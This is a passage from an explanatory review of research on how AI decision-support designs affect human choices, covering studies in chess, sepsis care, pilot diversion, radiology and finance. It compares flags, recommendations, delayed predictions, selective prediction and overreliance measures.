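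A system can also direct attention to information that nobody has collected yet. Zhang and colleagues mention a redesigned tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The redesigned tool suggests which laboratory tests would most reduce uncertainty about a patient, while the original gave only a risk score and an alert.

Directing attention burdens people who were already looking in the right place. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that clinicians often complain that systems add to their work by highlighting irrelevant cases or cases they already know about. In the crisis-call experiment, replacing advice with flags weakened a biased model's influence, but flags stop having any effect if people learn to ignore them.

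### Flags and revealed moves in chess

Chess engines play far better than any human, so researchers can use them to compare flags with recommendations when the AI is almost always right. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2025 working paper by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, reports such a comparison, which they also summarised in an article for the business schools INSEAD and Wharton. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, from amateurs to professionals, including 36 with official master titles. They played full games under three conditions. In some games, the AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the same moments as important but didn't suggest a move. In the rest, players had no help.

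Revealed moves improved the decision at the critical moment more than flags did, but players then made more mistakes, took longer over their moves and struggled to regain their rhythm. Poulidis and colleagues call this decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to an interrupted train of thought and reduced effort. Flags led players to slow down and think, which improved both the flagged move and the moves that followed.

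Both kinds of help were better than none, so the later mistakes did not cancel the benefit of the revealed moves. Expert players got over 70% of that benefit from flags alone, while weaker players got less. The article reports no other effect sizes and does not compare how many games players won with each kind of help. The experiment therefore supports using flags to keep players engaged, but doesn't establish that flags produce better results over a whole game.

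Chess players normally have to decide for themselves which positions deserve long thought. When a reliable engine flags a position, they know that a careful search will be worthwhile, and when it doesn't, they can probably save their time for later. Hospital alerts are much less reliable than a chess engine's flags, so a doctor who searched as hard after every alert would often find nothing.

Reduced effort may not be the only reason for the later mistakes. A player who copies the engine's move enters a position they did not choose and may not understand, whereas one who responds to a flag with their own move has at least thought about what comes next.

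### Why the best move can be bad advice

An engine rates a move by its outcome if the player continues to play extremely well. Suppose one move wins only if the player then finds four difficult moves in a row, and loses otherwise. A second move leads to a simple position in which most players would score 0.6 on average, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The engine ranks the first move higher. But a player who finds each difficult move 70% of the time would find all four only 24% of the time (0.7⁴), for an expected score of 0.24. This player would do better with the second move. The first is better only for players who find each difficult move more than about 88% of the time.

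Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, built an algorithm that takes this into account. It recommends the move with the highest expected score when the person plays the rest of the game themselves. The benefit of stepping in at a given position is

gain = expected score after the suggested move − expected score if the person chooses the move

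Both scores assume that a player of the same strength makes all the later moves. If the AI may step in only once in a game, it should ideally do so where this gain is largest. But it can't see the rest of the game in advance, so it has to weigh the gain now against the chance of a larger one later.

To estimate the scores, Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from games on the website Lichess. The network receives the players' rating, a measure of strength, and predicts the move people at that level would make and the likely result. The researchers then simulated a single intervention in 500,000 positions, at five levels from 800 (beginners) to 2400 (very strong players). Value-aware moves led to better results than the engine Stockfish's moves at every level. The advantage was over two percentage points at 800 but only about 0.3 at 2400, because strong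 players come closer to the perfect play that the engine assumes.

The advantage also depended on how often the AI chose the move. For simulated beginners, the value-aware moves led to better results than Stockfish's even when the AI chose up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, they did so only when the AI chose up to about 5%. With more frequent help, Stockfish's moves led to better results, because the engine often also chose the moves in the difficult positions it had created. A recommendation that works well when the AI will also help with the next step can therefore be bad advice for someone who will take that step alone.

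Twenty players from local chess clubs then played 600 games against the network. Each game began from a position in which the player had just made a typical human move, Stockfish's move or the value-aware move. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better with the value-aware move than with either alternative, and in the weakest group the advantage over Stockfish's move exceeded 35 percentage points. Players rated 2000 to 2400 did equally well with Stockfish's move and the value-aware move.

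The large advantage comes partly from the choice of positions. Narayanan and colleagues used only positions where their model predicted that the value-aware move would do at least 20 points better than both alternatives, because detecting the differences of 0.3 to 2.5 points in ordinary positions would have required tens of thousands of games. The model predicted a 20-point advantage for the strongest group too, but none appeared. The experiment confirms that such positions exist for weaker players but gives little evidence of how common they are. The players also could not choose whether to accept the suggested move, so the study does not measure how people respond to advice.

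The same network could support an information-only design that shows the expected score for players of the user's strength after each move the user is considering, and leaves the choice to the user. Narayanan and colleagues did not test such a display.

### Projecting what each option would lead to

Sivaraman and colleagues built a display of this kind for doctors who treat sepsis in intensive care. The main treatments are fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, and drugs that remove excess fluid. Each time the doctor selects a plan, the display shows the estimated risk that the patient will need a second-line drug under that plan and how often similar patients received it. The display was one of several interfaces the researchers explored with 25 physicians, who thought aloud while deciding on complex cases.

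In the formula for expected payoff, a projection supplies the probability of each outcome under each action and leaves the payoffs to the person. But if the display projects only one outcome, the doctor can try every plan and pick the one with the lowest risk. That lowest number then works as a recommendation, just as the highest total did in a display of weights of evidence. The doctor still has a choice to make when the display shows several risks and reducing one increases another. For example, too much fluid can collect in a patient's lungs, while drugs that raise blood pressure can disturb the heart's rhythm. How much of one risk to accept to avoid the other depends on the patient.

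Projections are also harder to get right than ordinary predictions. To predict whether a patient will die, a model can learn from what happened to similar patients. To project what would happen under a treatment, it must also allow for the reasons why doctors gave that treatment to some patients and withheld it from others. Suppose a drug reduces the death rate among both mild and severe cases, and doctors give it mostly to severe ones:

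| Patients | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Severe cases | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 365 (36.5%) | 1,000 | 150 (15%) |

A model that left out severity would project a 36.5% risk of death with the drug and 15% without it, although the drug helps both groups. Including severity fixes this only if the hospital's records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices. A projection can therefore be badly wrong even when the model predicts deaths accurately. The doctor cannot easily learn of the error from experience, because each patient receives only one of the plans.

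Projections that depend mostly on physics are much safer. A flight computer can estimate how much fuel will remain at each airport the crew might choose, and the estimate doesn't depend on which airports earlier crews preferred.

### Pilots choosing where to divert

Airline pilots need such estimates to choose another airport when a technical failure, a medical emergency or bad weather keeps them from reaching their destination. Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of a tablet tool for this decision with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. All four listed nearby airports with their runways and weather, the time to reach each one and the fuel left on arrival.

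- The baseline version added nothing to this list and became available only when the emergency occurred.
- The recommendation version also appeared only in an emergency. It ranked the airports, recommended up to three, and marked possible problems in yellow or red.
- The continuous version was available throughout the flight. It marked possible problems but never ranked or recommended an airport. After an emergency, it adjusted the marks, so a crosswind that was harmless in normal flight might turn red after an engine failure.
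- The combined version worked like the continuous one during normal flight and gave recommendations in an emergency.

Eight pilots used each version, and all of them dealt with the same three emergencies. In the most revealing one, a power cut closed the airport at Hamburg, the flight's destination. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but many other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and the tool had no data on traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool considered only the data in the table.

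| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both together | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The remaining pilots favoured Berlin for other reasons, such as its shorter distance. Only the recommendation version differed significantly from the baseline (p = 0.02). Zhang and colleagues did not test the AI versions against each other on this measure. The same kind of test, comparing recommendations with the other two versions, gives p-values of about 0.30 for continuous support and 0.16 for the combined version, so chance could easily explain either difference.

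Continuous support could still steer pilots. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots with the baseline version saw the same runway reports and dismissed them as harmless. Many pilots who saw the red marks also considered the runways safe but found the colour hard to ignore, and one looked more closely at Hanover because of it. Half of the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover without considering traffic, although the tool had not recommended it. Directing attention to one problem can draw it away from another that the system doesn't know about.

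The versions also differ in more than one way, so the cause of the results is hard to identify. Compared with the recommendation version, continuous support removed the recommendations and gave pilots earlier access to the tool. The combined version kept the recommendations and changed only when pilots got access, and three pilots overlooked the traffic, compared with six in the recommendation version. This might mean that what pilots do before they see a recommendation matters more than whether they see one. However, pilots had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, which was little use when their destination closed an hour before arrival. With only eight pilots per version, the pattern needs testing in a larger study.

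The other two emergencies produced almost no disagreement. After an engine failure on a flight from Geneva, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, as the tool recommended. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, 31 chose Casablanca. The researchers had expected pilots to resist that recommendation, because four other pilots had said beforehand that they would rather stay in Europe. But seven of the eight pilots without AI chose Casablanca too, so the tool can hardly explain the choice.

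These two cases are more informative about speed. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster than those with the baseline, pilots with continuous support 99 seconds faster, and pilots with both 119 seconds faster. The 85-second difference was not significant at the 5% level. In the heart attack case, recommendations alone saved no time over the baseline, because pilots stopped to check the recommended airport. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). Many had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. The researchers timed each decision from when the pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode, so these figures exclude any earlier preparation and the minutes spent dealing with the failed engine.

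In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots valued the tool most for putting information in one place, which even the baseline version did. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the coloured marks, which they found less patronising, although the marks misled some of them. Each pilot worked alone, whereas a real cockpit has a second pilot who might have thought of the traffic.

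### Status and command displays

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared giving pilots information with giving them instructions. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches, during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had a status display that described the icing, nine had a command display that showed how to respond, and nine had neither.

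Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the system was accurate, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with none. The harm was greater with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable system.

Perfect reliability is a stricter condition than their results require. If a is the share of cases in which the system is right, a command display does better on average when

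a / (1 − a) > extra harm when wrong / extra benefit when right

Both quantities compare the command display with the status display. If a wrong command does ten times as much extra harm as a right one does extra good, the command display is better only when the system is right more than 91% of the time. If the ratio is 100 to 1, the threshold rises to 99%. If right commands help no more than accurate status information, the status display is better unless the system is always right.

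A military simulation produced a similar result, but only when the system was fairly reliable. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people matched friendly units with enemy targets. Information automation listed the possible pairings and the facts about them, while three forms of decision automation ranked or recommended pairings. When the more reliable system made an error, accuracy fell further with decision automation than with information automation. The less reliable system's errors lowered accuracy with both.

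Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments on automation. More automation generally improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when the automation failed. These problems were most likely to appear when a system went from analysing information to selecting an action. This supports distinguishing between those two kinds of system, although the icing experiment and the red marks on wet runways show that information can do harm even when the system doesn't select an action.

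### When to name the action

Modern airliners carry a system to prevent mid-air collisions. It first alerts the crew to nearby traffic, which directs their attention, and then tells them to climb or descend if the danger increases. By then the crew may have only seconds to react. Poulidis and colleagues give such an instruction as an example of when acting fast is more important than careful thought. Crews also have reason to follow the instruction because, when both aircraft carry the equipment, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A pilot who acted on their own judgement instead could cause a collision.

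Time pressure alone does not make a recommendation useful, as the heart attack case shows. Pilots had good reason to hurry, but those who received only a recommendation used up the time it might have saved by checking it. An instruction saves time when people can follow it without checking, which is sensible only if the system is very reliable in that situation. Collision avoidance meets this condition better than choosing an airport does, because it depends mainly on the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The best airport may depend on traffic, medical care and the airline's plans, and the tool may lack data on these.

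Novices are also more likely to need a named action. A weak chess player who sees a flag learns that a strong move exists but not how to find it, and a tired or overloaded expert may be in the same position. Yet the engine's best move was most often the wrong advice for weak players. A recommendation for a novice should therefore name an action that the novice can carry through. For a junior doctor at night, that might be to call a senior colleague, even if an expert in the same situation would start the procedure at once.

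## Choosing when a prediction is shown or withheld

A system can delay showing its answer, or withhold it in some cases. Software for the head CT might already have computed "bleed: 97%" when the radiologist opens the scan, but its designers can still choose when that figure appears.

| Design | What the radiologist sees, in order |
|---|---|
| Judging first | The scan alone, then, after recording a reading, the software's answer and a chance to revise |
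| On request | The scan, with a button that reveals the answer |
| Only on disagreement | The scan alone, then an alert if the recorded reading conflicts with the software's answer |
| Selective prediction | The scan and the answer together in most cases, and in the rest a message that the software is withholding its answer |

The radiologist may override the software in all four designs. The designs differ in how much the radiologist has thought about the case before the software's answer appears, and in whether it appears at all.

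### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People's estimates tend to stay close to the first figure they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Someone who commits to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer cannot have anchored on it.

RisCanvi, a tool used in prisons in Catalonia, Spain, rates the risk that an inmate will reoffend, and an official then confirms or modifies the rating. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) cite reports that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. In their experiment, which used the same "confirm" and "modify" buttons, 150 participants from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of each defendant's guilt as high, medium or low.

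One group first saw the verdict of a supposed AI system, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement on a separate screen. The other group gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or modified the AI's verdict. In the last of the three cases, the AI's verdict contradicted the witness statements.

| Right answers when the AI was wrong | AI's verdict first | Own judgement first |
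|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with no AI verdict on screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Answer when confirming or modifying the AI's verdict | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The large difference in the first row is between people who had already seen a wrong verdict and people who had not. In the second row, where both groups had seen the verdict, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.256). People who judged before seeing the verdict were therefore more accurate in their first judgement, but not measurably more accurate in their final one.

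Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI and 32 gave the right answer, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". The AI's error seems to have made people doubt evidence they had read correctly. Counting only how often people agreed with a wrong AI would have missed most of this harm.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine clearer cases and a finer scale for people's own judgements. In the three cases where the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing its verdict again made better first judgements. But once everyone had seen the verdict, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases, compared with 29.5% of the others. Both experiments tested lay people judging guilt, so officials who assess prisoners might respond differently.

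Other evidence favours withholding a prediction until people have made their own. In an experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, people estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate, saw an algorithm's figure and then revised were more accurate than those who saw the figure first or not at all. In another study they describe, people who had made their own prediction seldom changed it after seeing the computer's. This protects people from wrong predictions but also keeps them from benefiting from correct ones.

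A person's first judgement can be useful even if they later abandon it, as long as someone records it. When the recorded judgement conflicts with the AI's verdict, the case is worth reviewing. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI for a second opinion and having a separate person or committee settle disagreements.

### Cognitive forcing

Having people judge a case before they see the prediction is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that makes them think instead of quickly accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such steps to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

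Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "forcing" designs, which withhold an AI's suggestion at first. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Two ordinary displays showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Of the forcing designs, one showed them only after the participant clicked a button, another only after the participant gave an answer, and the third only after a 30-second wait.

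| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on them. It made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Based on the averages, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it when the AI was right. This loss is smaller than the gain when the AI was wrong, but it applied to three times as many meals. If these rates held elsewhere, forcing would lower overall accuracy wherever the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

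The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a simple delay. The benefit depended on the person. Among participants who enjoy demanding mental work, forcing raised from 2% to 11% the share who got the whole task right when the suggestion was wrong. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. People did best against wrong suggestions with the designs they liked and trusted least, so these designs are hard to introduce where users can refuse them.

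Forcing designs do not always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work.

### Showing the answer on request

A button that reveals the AI's answer leaves the person in control and avoids the resistance that unwanted advice can provoke, but people may not press it. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, checks clinicians' work with a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's language models. Clinicians had to request help from early versions. Thitu (2025) reports in *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* that few did because asking interrupted their work, even though the suggestions were accurate. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary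 Care* (2025) reports that clinicians used the first version in about 60% of visits.

Asking for a second opinion also requires some doubt. A radiologist who is sure that a scan is normal has no reason to press the button, so the design gives little protection against confident mistakes.

Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background and flag possible errors as clinicians typed their notes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of AI assistance at 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, the tool led to more complete notes and better treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, a difference that was not significant. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a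 modest benefit or harm.

### Alerts only when the two disagree

A breast screening system used in Germany delays its warning until the radiologist has made a decision. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied its use at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every woman's mammograms independently. A radiologist who uses the software, made by the company Vara, works in this order:

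1. The list of waiting examinations shows a "normal" tag on those the AI considers clearly unsuspicious.
2. The radiologist reads the images without further help.
3. If the radiologist judges an examination normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears and marks the suspicious area.
4. The radiologist accepts or rejects the alert.

If either radiologist finds the examination suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

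Among 260,739 women screened with the software, the AI rated 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious and displayed an alert for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues believe these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

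After statistical adjustment, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The recall rate was no higher (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3). However, radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and some used it mainly for those tagged "normal". The adjustment was meant to correct for this, but a randomised trial would be stronger evidence.

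More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have become dangerous. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn whether fewer cancers appear between screenings. The study also had no group that saw the AI's predictions from the start, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from delaying them.

The "normal" tag is an ordinary prediction shown before the radiologist's own reading, and it has the usual risks. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on an examination with the tag and 30 seconds on one without a prediction. Among examinations that the AI classified as normal, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group. The rate may have been lower in the AI group because the tag made radiologists less watchful, or because they moved the more worrying examinations to their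 other software.

If a question has only two possible answers, alerting a person that the AI disagrees also reveals the AI's prediction, so the person may still follow it when it is wrong. No alert appears when the person and the AI make the same mistake. A radiologist who has learned to expect an alert after every miss may take its absence as confirmation that the reading is correct.

### The rule for withholding a prediction

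Vara's software gave neither a "normal" tag nor a high-suspicion rating to about 39% of the examinations in the AI group, because it was not confident enough either way. This is selective prediction. The usual rule starts from a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be yes, and sets two thresholds:

- below the lower threshold, the AI answers no
- above the upper threshold, the AI answers yes
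- between the two, it withholds its answer and leaves the case to a person

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues applied this rule to photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, many of which show no animal. They tested many pairs of thresholds on photographs with known answers, scoring each pair on the combined accuracy of the AI and people, with a penalty for every photograph sent to a person. The pair they chose sent about 1% of photographs to people, which they estimated would reduce the human work from about 302 hours a month to at most three. The AI was right on 97.8% of the photographs it classified itself and 57.7% of those it sent to people.

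In this system, the AI decides the cases it is confident about, as in the fact-checking system described earlier. In a clinic, the software would show its prediction in those cases and the clinician would still decide. Either way, the designer has to estimate how well people will do on the remaining cases. Designers usually base this estimate on how people performed without AI, which assumes that being told the AI has deferred will not change how people decide.

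Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption with 198 people and 80 photographs that the AI had deferred on, chosen so that its hidden prediction was right for exactly half. Each photograph appeared alone, with a message that the AI had deferred, with the AI's prediction, or with both. People were right 58.4% of the time when the photograph appeared alone and 61.9% when they learned only that the AI had deferred, a significant improvement. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. But participants knew that the AI sometimes deferred, so they may have taken the absence of a message to mean that a photograph was easy. Part of the difference could therefore come from people taking less care when they saw no message.

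Showing the prediction lowered people's accuracy. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. At these rates, showing predictions helps overall only if more than 63% of them are right. The AI was right on only 57.7% of the photographs it would normally pass on, so withholding those predictions was sensible.

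### When people read silence as an answer

Withholding a prediction can also cause errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a study of 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient may have any combination of them. The clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment for each cause.

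Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. In three of those six cases, the researchers had marked at least one of the AI's predictions for withholding. One group of clinicians saw the marked predictions anyway. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place, along with the AI's remaining predictions. The researchers chose what to withhold using the known diagnoses, not a confidence rule. They marked every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of the marked predictions.

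| Decisions on the marked conditions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment, which Jabbour and colleagues note may be the more harmful error for these patients. They compared each AI group with decisions made without AI but did not report a direct test between the two AI groups, so the advantage of 55% over 50% is uncertain. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue might explain some of the undertreatment, which was almost equally common in both AI groups.

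Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction to mean that the condition was absent. That would be reasonable with many warning systems. In the earlier example of software that flags bleeding, no flag meant a low score, so the absence of a flag lowered the chance of a bleed from 20% to 2.7%. A selective system instead withholds its prediction when its score is in the middle, and the risk in those cases may be well above average.

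Suppose 144 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the software divides them as follows:

| Software's output | Scans | Bleeds | Chance of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bleed" | 110 | 100 | 91% |
| "No bleed" | 790 | 8 | 1% |
| No answer | 100 | 36 | 36% |

A radiologist who treated "no answer" as "no bleed" would miss 36 bleeds, far more than the eight that the software itself labels wrongly.

The problem occurred even though clinicians in the selective group had to confirm that a withheld prediction could be either positive or negative. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the predictions still on the screen also contributed. A clinician who sees a prediction that pneumonia is likely has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and may think less about heart failure if the AI gives no prediction for it. In the Serengeti experiment, people answered only one question about each photograph,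 so no answer to another question could distract them.

Experience with decision-support tools may limit the increase in false negatives under selective prediction. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the false-negative rate was only 2 percentage points higher with selective prediction than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the others. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group also included more physicians. A real system would also be less accurate than the study's at choosing which predictions to withhold. A rule that withholds low-confidence predictions would still show those that are confident but wrong, so clinicians would see some of the most misleading ones.

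### How abstention affects the AI's other advice

If an AI sometimes gives no answer, people may treat the answers it does give differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. Each decision had two good options, and any advice the AI gave supported one of them.

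One group received advice on all eight tasks. The other group had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two tasks. The researchers picked those two at random from tasks three to six, so whether advice was missing did not depend on the problem. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two tasks, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

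| Participants | AI always advised | AI had abstained twice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention increased acceptance among the self-rated experts. Acceptance fell among the others, but not significantly. The difference between the two groups' responses to abstention was significant. Because the others were about three times as numerous, the two changes almost cancel out in the average. People's actual accuracy on the tasks, unlike their self-rated skill, did not predict how they responded to abstention.

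Among self-rated experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance of the AI's advice was similar in both groups before the first abstention. Afterwards, it was 67.2% in the group with abstentions, while in the group that always received advice it fell from 56.7% to 41.4%. Abstaining therefore seems mainly to have prevented a decline in acceptance. Self-rated experts also found the tasks less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes abstained, but Wolczynski and colleagues attribute only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance to the lower mental demand.

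The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of withholding advice. On two tasks, the group that always received advice was told to pick the other good option even when their own choice was already good. Such advice is correct but useless, and it might irritate someone who knows the subject. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people who were contradicted more often accepted less advice later, but they had few self-rated experts to test this on.

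The AI's advice was also never wrong, so the experiment could not measure overreliance. If a real system withholds advice when its confidence is low, its remaining advice should be more accurate, so people would have good reason to accept it more often. They might then accept more of the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

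## Trust, effort and skill over repeated use

When an AI sometimes withheld its advice, people responded differently to the advice it gave later, so the effects of a design can outlast a single decision. Over months of use, a design may also influence whether people want to use the system and how well they work without it. To study this, researchers have to distinguish what people think of a system from what they do with it.

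### Measuring trust and reliance

Suppose three radiologists each read 100 scans, record a first reading, see the software's answer and then give a final reading. For each of them, the first reading and the software's answer are both right on 70 scans and both wrong on 10. Only the software is right on another 10, and only the radiologist is right on the last 10. Afterwards, they rate their trust in the software from 0 to 10.

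| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Final readings that match the software's answer | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Switched when only the software was right | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Kept their own reading when only they were right | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct final readings | 80 | 80 | 86 |

Readers A and B trust the software equally and are equally accurate, but A relies on it more. Readers B and C rely on it equally, but C is more accurate despite trusting it much less, because C is better at choosing when to switch.

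Researchers call the third and fourth rows relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Thirteen measured overreliance, a measure that can exaggerate the AI's influence. For example, Reader C's final reading matched the software's answer on 12 of the 20 scans that the software got wrong, but C had already made the same mistake alone on ten of those 12.

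The relative measures require people to judge each case before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Answering first can change how people respond, so the results may not apply where the advice appears immediately. Twenty of the experiments also used people without relevant expertise, and most measured reliance in one-off interactions.

These measures don't apply directly to information-only designs. Researchers who know what a hidden model predicted can check whether people reached the same conclusion, as in the house-price experiment. Otherwise, they can compare accuracy, misses, false alarms and time between people who have the information and people who don't. They can also ask whether people trust the evidence, but the answer won't show whether the evidence improved their decisions.

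Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used a measure of improvement that works for both kinds of design:

gain = (later accuracy − earlier accuracy) / (1 − earlier accuracy)

Someone who improves from 60% to 80% accuracy has made half of the possible improvement, a gain of 0.5. If accuracy falls, the formula divides the change by the earlier accuracy instead. The gain while people have the AI's help measures the immediate benefit of that help, and the gain on later questions without it measures learning.

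### How the right to override affects adoption

People often reject a model once they know that it makes mistakes, even if their own are larger. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept a model more readily if they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants in three groups chose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

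| What participants could change if they used the model | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can correct little of a typical error of 17.5, so having some control seems to have mattered more to people than having enough to fix the model's mistakes.

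In both experiments, people who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors on average, because more of them used the model. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use a model again. Those whose adjustments had been limited went on to perform better than those who had been free to change the forecasts.

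Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same task but found that adjustments lowered accuracy. Their 292 participants, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, chose between forecasts from a model and forecasts from another person, which they knew were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the forecasts unchanged, while the other could adjust them. The group that could not adjust forecasts chose the model 66% of the time. Being allowed to adjust them raised this by 7 percentage points, but also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = 0.04).

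Participants who could adjust the forecasts changed 63% of them. They changed forecasts with large errors (26 percentiles or more) slightly less often than other forecasts, and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake". But participants saw only the facts that the model had used and received no feedback, so they had little chance of recognising its large errors. The child protection workers described earlier were better able to recognise errors because they had information that the algorithm lacked.

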